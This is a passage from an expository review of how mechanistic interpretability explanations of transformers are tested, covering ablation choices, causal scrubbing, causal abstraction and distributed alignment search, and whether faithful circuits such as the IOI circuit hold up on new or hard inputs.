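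Results for small sets of heads are more stable. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) looked for heads in Pythia-410M that respond to how often two symbols appear in a prompt. They measured how much of this response disappears when they ablate the chosen heads (at most 12 of the model's 384), and how much they can reproduce by patching in activations from prompts with the opposite counts. Their score for the second test penalises overshooting. The table shows the lowest scores across eight replacement methods.

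| Order of the symbols | Lowest removal score | Lowest reproduction score |
|---|---|---|
| One symbol first | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| The other symbol first | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Alternating | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Random heads from the same layers scored below 0.1 in the main experiment, so the conclusion that the chosen heads matter holds for every replacement method. However, Li and colleagues had set pass marks of 0.85 for removal and 0.70 for reproduction, and the lowest removal score in each of the four rows is below 0.85. The evidence that these heads matter is therefore stronger than the evidence that they account for 85% of the response.

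If researchers can use only one ablation, mean ablation may be fairly safe. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that it is more likely to underrate a circuit than to overrate it, because pushing activations away from plausible values should hurt performance much more often than it helps. That is reasonable for damage caused by unusual activations, but it doesn't cover cases where ablation removes heads that oppose the right answer, which can raise a score above 100%.

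How well a faithfulness score predicts behaviour depends mainly on what information the ablation leaves in place. Averages over IOI sentences carry the information that a name comes next, so even a perfect score would give no reason to trust the circuit on sentences where the model might not output a name.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a way to choose the replacement value that doesn't depend on a researcher's judgement. They distinguish two kinds of damage. Replacing a name mover's activation deletes the information that the answer is Mary, which is the effect researchers want to measure. If the replacement comes from a sentence about Gary, it also inserts false information that later layers may use, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Zeros and averages can also cause spoofing if they conflict with what the rest of the model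 has computed.

Optimal ablation replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

M(x) is the intact model's output on prompt x, M(x, a) is its output when a replaces the activation, and L measures the difference between the two outputs. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent, starting from the average activation.

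No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than a*. Every such replacement is either a fixed value or a value drawn at random, independently of the prompt. The best fixed value is a*, and drawing values at random can't do less damage on average than using it. If zeros or resampling do more damage than a*, the excess must come from spoofing, because a* contains no information about the prompt either.

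The excess is large. For the median attention head or MLP on the IOI task, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson also searched for the best IOI circuits with 1,000 edges under each ablation. The KL divergence between circuit and model was 62% smaller with optimal ablation than with mean ablation, 88% smaller than with resampling and 32% smaller than with activations from a matched prompt that had different names.

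Li and Janson also compared these automatically found circuits with hand-made ones. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a gap 29% smaller than the hand-made IOI circuit's. Under the other ablations, the search found circuits with fewer edges and gaps 84 to 85% smaller. They take this as evidence for optimal ablation, because the hand-made circuit came from careful study and should score well on a good test. This argument is partly circular, because one reason people trusted the hand-made circuit was that it had scored 87% under mean ablation.

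A constant fitted to IOI prompts, like an average over them, may still contain the signal that a name comes next. Optimal ablation therefore measures how well the model could do if the component had no information about the particular prompt. It is a good choice for measuring a component's importance, but a researcher who wants to know how the model recognises that a name comes next would need a different ablation.

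### How strong is an ablation?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to compare replacement values on one scale. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The strength, or dose, of replacing such a neuron's activation with a value v is:

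λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 replaces the activation with its value on the other statement.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2 × (4 − 0) / (2 − 6), or −2. This does more than remove the signal that the statement is true, because it pushes the activation well below its value on the false statement. On the false statement, swapping the two activations in the formula gives +2, so zeroing the neuron strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove.

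Averages are better overall but can give extreme doses for particular pairs. If the two activations are 4.1 and 3.9, and the average over the dataset is 4.5, the dose on the first statement is 2 × (4 − 4.5) / (3.9 − 4.1), or 5. Ahmad and colleagues saw doses as large as 5.1 in their data. Resampling from an even mix of true and false statements either leaves the activation almost unchanged or swaps it for the opposite value, with roughly equal probability.

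The dose matters because other parts of the model respond to it. When researchers ablate an important component, later components often appear to compensate. Ahmad and colleagues found that many of these later components were already counteracting the important one before the ablation, and that weakening it reduced this counteraction. The response was close to linear for doses between −1 and +1. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two others fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model).

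Two ablations of the same neuron can therefore produce different amounts of apparent compensation because one is stronger than the other. This could explain some of the disagreement between faithfulness scores, but Ahmad and colleagues only conjecture a link to circuit discovery. Their main experiments cover one task with two possible answers, where a single number can describe the signal. In the IOI circuit, which they also tested, seven of the ten heads they could examine followed the same kind of line.

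### Matched controls

An ablation can also be implemented incorrectly. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for zeroing single heads in GPT-2 small. The program zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed all 12 heads together, so it removed a bit of every head. Huang compared this with the correct method on a copying task, where the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. The two methods' measurements of each head's effect had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

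Huang then tested the correct method against controls, using half of the prompts to choose the five most important heads and the other half to measure their effects. On the second half, ablating one of these heads cut the probability of the right word by about a third on average, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads and about 5% for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind matched the chosen five.

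This shows that the heads matter for copying, but they might matter for every task. Huang therefore subtracted the effect that ablating the same heads had on an arithmetic task. The difference was larger for the chosen heads than for most random ones, but not reliably so (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a larger run (p = 0.274). The chosen heads did pass this test in DistilGPT2, a smaller model. GPT-2 never got the arithmetic right, so its accuracy couldn't fall, and Huang instead measured the probability it gave to the correct answer.

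Researchers could apply the same controls to a faithfulness score by comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size, and by checking whether it also preserves performance on unrelated tasks. Mueller and colleagues did the first check for IOI in GPT-2 small. The faithfulness of random circuits was on average 0.75 away from 1 (100%), compared with about 0.03 for the best methods, so the ablation alone doesn't explain those methods' high scores. Huang used only zero ablation, and acknowledges that some of the measured effects could come from the unusual activations it creates.

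## What does causal scrubbing test that circuit faithfulness does not?

A circuit's faithfulness score does not depend on what the explanation says each component does. In causal scrubbing, researchers also replace activations inside the circuit with others that should carry the same information if the explanation is right. If the explanation is wrong about what a component detects, the model's performance should fall.

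Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. A hypothesis has three parts: the model written as a graph of computations, a smaller graph whose nodes compute things a person can understand, and a mapping from the smaller graph's nodes to the model's. Under the hypothesis, any part of the model that the mapping leaves out is unimportant.

Suppose a model receives three numbers and has to say whether either of the first two is even. The hypothesis is that component A detects whether the first number is even, B does the same for the second, and D answers yes if either of them finds an even number. Component C and the third number play no part. To test this on the input (4, 7, 9), where the right answer is yes, a program works backwards from the output:

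1. D should say yes here, so pick a random input on which D should also say yes, such as (3, 8, 1).
2. On that input, A should find an odd number and B an even one. Pick a separate random input for each that matches, such as (5, 2, 6) for A and (9, 6, 0) for B.
3. A should use only the first number, so run A with 5 in first place and the other numbers from a random input. Run B in the same way, with 6 in second place.
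4. C should be irrelevant, so run it on a random input.
5. Compute D from these activations and compare the model's final output with the right answer for (4, 7, 9).

None of the original numbers is left, but the model should still output "yes" if the hypothesis is correct. If someone instead labels A "detects whether the first number is below 5", the circuit still consists of A, B and D, so its faithfulness doesn't change. But under the new label, causal scrubbing can replace A's activation on 4 with its activation on 3, and the model will often give the wrong answer.

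The program repeats this for many inputs and averages the loss. The usual score is loss recovered, calculated as for an SAE but with a different baseline. Researchers set 0% at the loss they get by randomly pairing the model's outputs with the answers to other inputs, rather than the loss from ablating the model. A score of 100% means that the swaps left the average loss unchanged.

### Parentheses

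Chan and colleagues first tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer that classifies sequences of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They believed that two attention heads check whether there are as many opening as closing parentheses, while a third checks that none closes before it opens. The intact model's loss was 0.0003, and the shuffled loss was 4.30.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
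|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads compare the counts and a third checks the order | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The two heads also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, plus how those two heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| As the second row, plus how the third head gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

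The first hypothesis scored 88% even though it leaves out something that the two heads check. The researchers could not tell this from the score and found the omission only when they tried a better label. The most detailed hypothesis had the lowest score, because each extra claim allows more swaps and so more chances to fail. Ranking these hypotheses by score would put an account with a known error above one that corrects the error and explains more of the model.

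The shuffled baseline is also very easy to beat. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57, which is 87% on this scale. The full hypothesis scored only 72%. That score is still informative because the classifier is extremely confident, so every error caused by a swap adds a lot to the loss. The hypothesis's accuracy of 82% is better than the 74% from always answering "unbalanced".

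### Induction heads

The other test concerned induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. If a text mentions "Dursley" and later reaches "Durs", an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Durs" and raises the probability of "ley". It does this by comparing a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens, then copying a value from wherever the query and key match.

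According to the standard account, the induction head's queries and values come directly from the tokens, and its keys come from a head in the layer below that attends to the previous token. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports tests of this account in a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. The baseline was harder than in the parenthesis test because the researchers gave only the induction heads a different text, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The scores are shares of that 0.053 increase.

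| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| All first-layer heads also contribute, through their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Queries and keys can use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads also supply queries and keys without any restriction | 91% |
| Instead of that, three of those heads supply queries as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

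The standard account's claims recovered 90% of the loss for values, 79% for keys and 51% for queries when tested separately, but only 35% when tested together. Separate tests alone would therefore have made the whole account look better than it was. The researchers preferred the final hypothesis to the one that scored 91% because the final one makes more specific claims about what the first layer does.

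These hypotheses specify which routes information takes, but not what the information means. In the small graph, every node passes on what it receives. Testing them is therefore close to measuring a circuit's faithfulness by resampling its missing connections, and makes little use of the method's ability to test labels.

Variengien, who helped find the IOI circuit, later applied causal scrubbing to it too. The hypothesis included all the MLPs and the circuit's heads, and every other path received a sentence from the same template with random names. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, called the IOI results "mediocre".

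Shlegeris also wrote, a few months after causal scrubbing came out, that he no longer knew what its scores meant. At 95%, he would have been inclined to think an explanation was basically right, but at lower scores he couldn't tell whether it was nearly right or too incomplete to be useful. He later said the team stopped working on interpretability because of these results, though he still considered the metric the most reasonable one available.

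### How false or empty hypotheses pass

A hypothesis that everything in the model matters scores 100%, because it permits no swaps. Less extreme hypotheses can also go partly untested. If a label is so specific that no other test input shares it, the program can only swap an activation for itself. A score therefore means little without some measure of how much the hypothesis allowed the program to change. Chan and colleagues had no settled way of rewarding specific hypotheses.

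A false hypothesis can also pass because its errors cancel out. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), the task is to add up a list of numbers whose last entry is always +1 or −1. The model's output is always 2 too high, so its average error is 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last number. Half of the time, the swap replaces that number with the same value, and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time, it turns +1 into −1, which lowers the output by 2 and makes it correct. In the remaining quarter, it turns −1 into +1, and the error rises to 4. The average is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though the swaps change the model's output on half of the inputs.

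Comparing outputs input by input would expose this. Chan and colleagues chose to compare averages because they did not want an explanation of good performance to also have to account for random noise in the model. That choice is reasonable for explaining why the average loss is low, but not for predicting particular answers.

Labels can even add information that the model lacks. For example, a model might play a quiz in which every answer is 0 or 1. Easy rounds give 2 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, hard rounds give 10 or −20, and passing gives 0. A model that can't work out any answers should guess in easy rounds and pass in hard ones. If the two kinds are equally common, it averages 0.25 points per round. Suppose the hypothesis is, falsely, that the model outputs its guess in easy rounds and the correct answer in hard ones. Scrubbing may then replace a hard round whose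 answer is 1 with any round in which the model supposedly outputs 1, including easy rounds where it guessed 1. The scrubbed model therefore answers about half of the hard rounds, always correctly, and its average rises to about 2.6 points.

Correlations cause similar problems in real networks. When Chan and colleagues split one of the parenthesis model's activations into pieces and drew each from a different input, the score rose from 77% to 84%, even though this made the hypothesis more demanding. They concluded that mixing the pieces had weakened misleading signals, and did not count the gain as evidence for the hypothesis.

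Causal scrubbing also gives the same score to any two labels that sort the test inputs into the same groups, because it uses labels only for that sorting. If every even number in the test data is below 100 and every odd number is above 100, "is even" and "is below 100" get the same score. The two labels give opposite predictions for the number 7, but scrubbing on these data cannot show which is right. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method will not detect when someone mistakes one feature for another that is highly correlated with it.

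Scheurer and colleagues point out that the same applies to whole blocks of computation. If one node of the hypothesis is labelled "sorts the list", any method of sorting passes. Breaking the node into steps would let causal scrubbing distinguish many of these methods, but it would still test each step only by how that step groups inputs.

The computation required limits how large a hypothesis researchers can test this way. The program traces every path backwards through the small graph, revisiting a component for each path that passes through it. With three important components in each of ten layers, each reading from all three in the layer below, there are 3¹⁰ or 59,049 paths. The full parenthesis hypothesis already combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

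Despite these problems, the score can work well when the model solves its task and the hypothesis is wrong in a simple way. Scheurer and colleagues wrote a program that adds four digits in a fixed order, and tested hypotheses with all 24 possible orders. The correct hypothesis had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers. As expected, the loss stayed at 0 when a hypothesis only swapped the two digits that the program adds first, and it rose as the hypothesised order got more of the intermediate sums wrong.

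### Intervening on the explanation as well

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, while causal abstraction also uses swaps that should change it. In the even-number example, the model outputs no for (3, 7, 9). Researchers replace A's activation with the one from (4, 1, 2) and make the matching change in the explanation, setting "the first number is even" to true. The explanation now gives the answer yes, and the model should too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the model and the explanation give the same answer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents a general theory of this approach and treats causal scrubbing as one of the methods it covers.

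Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction can each catch errors that the other misses, as Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) show in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*. An "explanation" in which every node just stores its inputs always passes causal scrubbing, but it fails under causal abstraction because it never produces an answer to compare with the model's. Causal scrubbing, however, can give separate copies of a component different inputs, one for each path, so it can expose errors that ordinary swaps miss. Interchange accuracy also compares answers one input at a time, so errors can't cancel in the average as they did in the addition example.

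Causal abstraction is somewhat closer to a test of prediction, because the explanation itself has to produce the answer. But it predicts the output of a model with altered activations rather than the output of the intact model, and usually on familiar kinds of prompt.

### Directions that only seem to carry information

To apply causal abstraction, researchers need to know where the model stores each variable. A variable may correspond to a direction in activation space instead of a neuron, so they often use distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses gradient descent to adjust a rotation of the activations until swapping values along certain directions changes the output as the explanation predicts.

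Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a search can find a direction that controls the output even though the model does not normally use it. A very small network is enough to see how. It receives a number x and returns it, using three neurons:

| Neuron | Normal value | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | x | 1 |

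Normally, only neuron 3 determines the output. Neuron 1 contains the number but has no effect, and neuron 2 could affect the output but never changes. Suppose researchers patch the direction that points equally along neurons 1 and 2, replacing its value on an input of 1 with its value on an input of 5. This splits the difference of 4 in neuron 1 between the two neurons, so neuron 1 rises from 1 to 3 and neuron 2 rises from 0 to 2. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the direction stored x. If the researchers instead replace neurons 1 and 2 completely with their values on the input 5, neuron 2 stays at 0 and the output stays at 1.

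Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in the IOI task. DAS identified a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although that layer contributes very little to the circuit. They also found a direction for the same information that the model does appear to use, and they confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They do not reject DAS altogether, and they consider searches in the residual stream less prone to the problem.

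In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They also argued that the cases found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. The reply gives good reason not to treat every direction with an inactive part as spurious. But a successful swap still does not show that the model normally uses the direction, and the three-neuron network is a counterexample. Showing normal use requires separate evidence, such as the effect of replacing the whole component.

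### Mappings that fit any explanation

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction permits far more complicated mappings between a model and an explanation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without a restriction of this kind, almost any explanation fits almost any network. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that each layer can produce every possible output. They also assume that the network solves the task and has room for the explanation's steps in the right order.

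The first three assumptions make the result possible. If a layer's activations still identify the input, a sufficiently powerful mapping can itself perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. It can recover the input, compute the answer the explanation predicts after a swap, and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings. Their explanation of the IOI task has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. They tested it on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest had learned the task. With a flexible eight-layer network as the mapping, interchange accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights. In the largest model, rotations reached near-perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained,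 and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own.

This favours simple mappings but doesn't fully justify them. Rotations sometimes had higher interchange accuracy than the model had on the task, so they too may learn part of the task themselves. And if a model stores a variable in a more complicated way, a rotation will miss it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of such a variable in a pretrained large language model, though small networks trained to repeat sequences do have them. Sutter and colleagues, however, consider the evidence strong for some concepts.

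Causal scrubbing involves no trained mapping, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. It swaps whole activations, so the result does not depend on whether a component encodes evenness linearly or nonlinearly. But the hypothesis that everything matters has much the same effect as an unrestricted mapping, because it guarantees a perfect score whatever the model is doing.

### Scores and new kinds of input

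No published study appears to have compared causal scrubbing scores with how well the same hypotheses predict a model's behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs. The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Sutter and colleagues, who trained a flexible mapping on IOI sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. Interchange accuracy was low, although similar mappings had scored highly on held-out sentences when the names overlapped. However, the experiment tested causal abstraction, not causal scrubbing, and it measured accuracy with activations swapped rather than in the unmodified model.

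Shlegeris proposed a test that would come closer. Researchers would use the scrubbing score to search for an explanation, then judge the result by whether it helped them construct inputs on which the model fails or distinguish different mechanisms behind the same behaviour. He later reported that there had been little follow-up work on causal scrubbing, which he thought was partly because it takes effort to implement and partly because it makes explanations look bad.

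## Do faithful explanations stay accurate on new kinds of input?

The most direct test is to take a simplified model that matches the original on familiar inputs and run both on unfamiliar ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers trained on strings of balanced brackets. The strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, the model had to find the most recent bracket that was still open, which could be a long way back.

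Each model had two layers with one attention head per layer. The first-layer head seemed to compute each position's nesting depth, and the second-layer head used this depth to find the matching bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second-layer head in three ways. Dimension reduction kept only the directions in which its queries and keys varied most. Clustering replaced each query and key with the nearest of a few typical ones. One-hot attention made the head attend only to its highest-scoring token. They fitted the dimensions and clusters to 1,000 training strings, while one-hot attention needed no fitting.

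With four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Clustering produced a similar gap. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original got about 75% right, and even a simplified model with eight dimensions failed on many strings 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly.

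One-hot attention matched the original model well on new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on the deeper strings. On those strings, the original head sometimes gave the most attention to the right bracket, but its attention to other brackets still caused a wrong prediction. One-hot attention removes the attention to other brackets. A researcher relying on dimension reduction would therefore underestimate the model's accuracy on deep strings, and one relying on one-hot attention would overestimate it, although both simplifications look excellent on familiar strings.

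Friedman and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reduced dimensions, which preserve whether a bracket's depth is odd or even but blur the finer differences in depth that the model needs for harder strings. A method that keeps the largest sources of variation in the activations can drop a feature that matters a great deal for generalisation, because the feature may account for little of that variation. SAEs have a similar weakness, since training them to reconstruct activations favours common features over rare ones. Probes built on SAE latents also lost accuracy on shifted data.

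The gap also appeared in larger models that predict the next character of computer code, which Friedman and colleagues trained on Java and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified models agreed with the originals less often on the new languages, but not on Java code with deeper nesting. The gap was largest for words that had already occurred in the same function. Simplifying one head, which appeared to be an induction head, lowered agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. They simplified only one head at a time, so an explanation that simplifies a whole circuit could do worse.

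### Variants of the same task

A circuit leaves its components intact and removes everything else, so it might generalise better than a compressed attention head. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, using GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and measured its faithfulness on related variants of the same task.

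The table counts the pairs of variants, across all three models, in which each circuit works on the other's prompts, only one does, or neither does. In entity binding, a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks what one box contains.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
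| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Of 272 transfers, counting each direction separately, 172 (63%) succeeded. Entity binding accounts for about three quarters of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Circuits for repeated sequences always transferred. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure whenever faithfulness dropped by more than the sampling noise, so some failures may involve only small drops.

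Other drops were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts that ask about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on similar prompts, but only 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth object. A reader could not have predicted this drop from the first score alone, and a person would probably consider both kinds of prompt the same task.

Using more varied prompts to find the circuit helps, but can make the circuit harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of addition and entity binding prompts and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. Each circuit below contains the top 5% of the model's connections.

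| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is at least as faithful on each task as the circuit made for that task, so it is a good choice for predicting the model by running a circuit. But 15% of its connections are shared only with the addition circuit and 55% only with the entity binding circuit, so it looks like two mechanisms joined together. This could mislead someone who wants to describe how the model works into looking for one algorithm that does both tasks. The mixed circuit also covers only the kinds of prompt used to make it.

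Changing the sentence template may be enough to change the circuit. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small matches singular and plural verbs to their subjects. The prompts fell into two groups of templates, and circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways. In one example, they patched a circuit found on another prompt to make plural verbs more likely, but singular verbs became more likely instead.

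### Failures on the original kind of prompt

A circuit with a good score can also fail on some prompts of the kind used to find it, because the usual score is an average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looks for the prompts on which three published circuits do worst: the IOI circuit, a circuit that predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation, and the greater-than circuit, which completes phrases about something that lasted from one year to a later one.

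For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 other prompts that supplied the replacement activations. They measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's for all million pairs.

| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

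If the model were certain of its next token, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of about 0.6%. The IOI circuit therefore does poorly on this test even on average, and far worse in its worst cases. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The prompts used only eight different objects, so other objects might cause failures too.

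Some of the divergence comes from the ablation. In the original IOI dataset, the replacement prompt differs only in its names, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also let the objects and places differ. For the Python circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same replacement prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to output "file" even though that word was not in the prompt being tested. Such failures show that information from outside the circuit can change the answer, but they partly result from the false information that the replacement adds.

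The greater-than circuit matched the model much more closely. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was the same as the model's. These cases were easy to explain. They had a late starting year, such as one ending in 94, so few answers were valid, but the replacement activations came from a year ending in 01, which allows almost any answer.

Wu and colleagues found that most of the extremely bad faithfulness scores on single prompts come from dividing by the intact model's preference when it is near zero. KL divergence doesn't involve dividing by this preference, so such divisions do not explain the IOI circuit's failures.

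Random sampling can give an upper limit on how common bad cases are. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that with 1,049 random prompts, the 99.5th percentile of the sample has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. Rarer failures are easy to miss, since a failure that affects one prompt in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 random prompts. The guarantee also applies only to the distribution the prompts came from, so it doesn't cover new kinds of input.

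### The model's own mistakes

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* separately examines the ordinary prompts that a model gets wrong, which are a natural set of hard cases. With mean ablation, the published IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and chose the same name as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts that GPT-2 got right, but on only 15.2% of those GPT-2 got wrong. Random guessing between the two possible names would match GPT-2 on about half of the prompts it got wrong. Circuits from three automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors.

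These errors are rare, so they barely affect the average score. In a test set of 26,000 prompts, GPT-2 made 225 errors, so always predicting the correct name would match its choice 99.1% of the time. At the agreement rates above, the published circuit would match it about 98.8% of the time. A highly faithful circuit can therefore predict the model's choices slightly less well than assuming the model is always right.

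Models often make errors when they barely prefer one answer, and a small disturbance could change such a choice. The researchers therefore compared errors with correct answers on which the model was equally undecided. The gap shrank or disappeared in several other tests but remained for every IOI circuit. The rarity of errors in the data used to find circuits does not fully explain the gap either. For one set of science questions, errors made up 38.4% of that data, yet a small circuit in Gemma-2-2B reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct answers and 54.4% of its errors. Some circuits showed no such gap, including one for the Python task that reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers.

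Many of the IOI errors that the published circuit misses came from attention heads it leaves out. The researchers restored 63 combinations of head and sentence position. On new prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors instead of 14.2%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. In the set of 26,000 prompts, it would reproduce about 137 more errors and about 106 fewer correct answers. Adding random heads did not work as well. The extension hardly improves overall prediction, but it makes the circuit much more useful for finding out why the model fails.

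Testing whether a circuit gets the right answer, rather than the model's answer, can hide this problem. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method for finding circuits that stay stable when the discovery data change. On ordinary photographs, an image classifier was right 78% of the time and its certified circuit 95% of the time. If both figures cover the same images, the circuit must disagree with the classifier on at least 17% of them. Those disagreements would make the circuit a less accurate account of what the classifier does, even though it may be a better classifier.

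### Was the explanation wrong, or did the mechanism change?

An explanation can fail on new inputs because it was already wrong or incomplete and the original inputs did not reveal the problem. Researchers then need to correct it. An explanation that is right about the original inputs can also fail because the model handles the new ones by a different mechanism. In that case, researchers need to say where the explanation stops applying and find another for the new inputs.

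Friedman and colleagues' simplified attention head is probably an incomplete explanation. The original head still finds matching brackets in unfamiliar patterns, but the simplified version fails because it lacks details that the original uses.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) describe an apparent change of mechanism in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could classify all of them correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The two rules give different answers for the string ")(", which has equal counts but is not properly nested.

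All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On strings where the nesting and counting rules give different answers, most models followed one rule or the other, but some one-layer models accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have used this shortcut on familiar strings, since it gets half of the unbalanced ones wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that it is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar data. If so, a correct account of how such a model handles familiar strings would still wrongly predict its answers on the new ones.

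The IOI circuit is harder to classify because its components generalise better than the description of what they do. If Mary is mentioned one extra time, the published description predicts that the model will fail, but it mostly does not. Nainani and colleagues also tried two extra mentions, so that Mary occurs three times and John twice. A model that suppresses the most repeated name should answer "John", but GPT-2 still preferred "Mary" on average, though less strongly than before.

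| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| One extra mention of Mary | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Two extra mentions | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit's faithfulness rises from 90% to 129% and then 259%. The circuit gets the right answer but reproduces almost none of the model's growing uncertainty.

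Nainani and colleagues found that the ablation causes this overconfidence. The circuit includes the connections that carry information about the second "John" to the heads that suppress repeated names, but not the ones that would carry information about a second "Mary". When researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, these heads receive only the information that John was repeated, and the circuit confidently outputs "Mary". The missing connections hardly matter on ordinary IOI sentences, because only John is repeated. The ablation therefore lets the circuit find the answer in a way that the intact model cannot.

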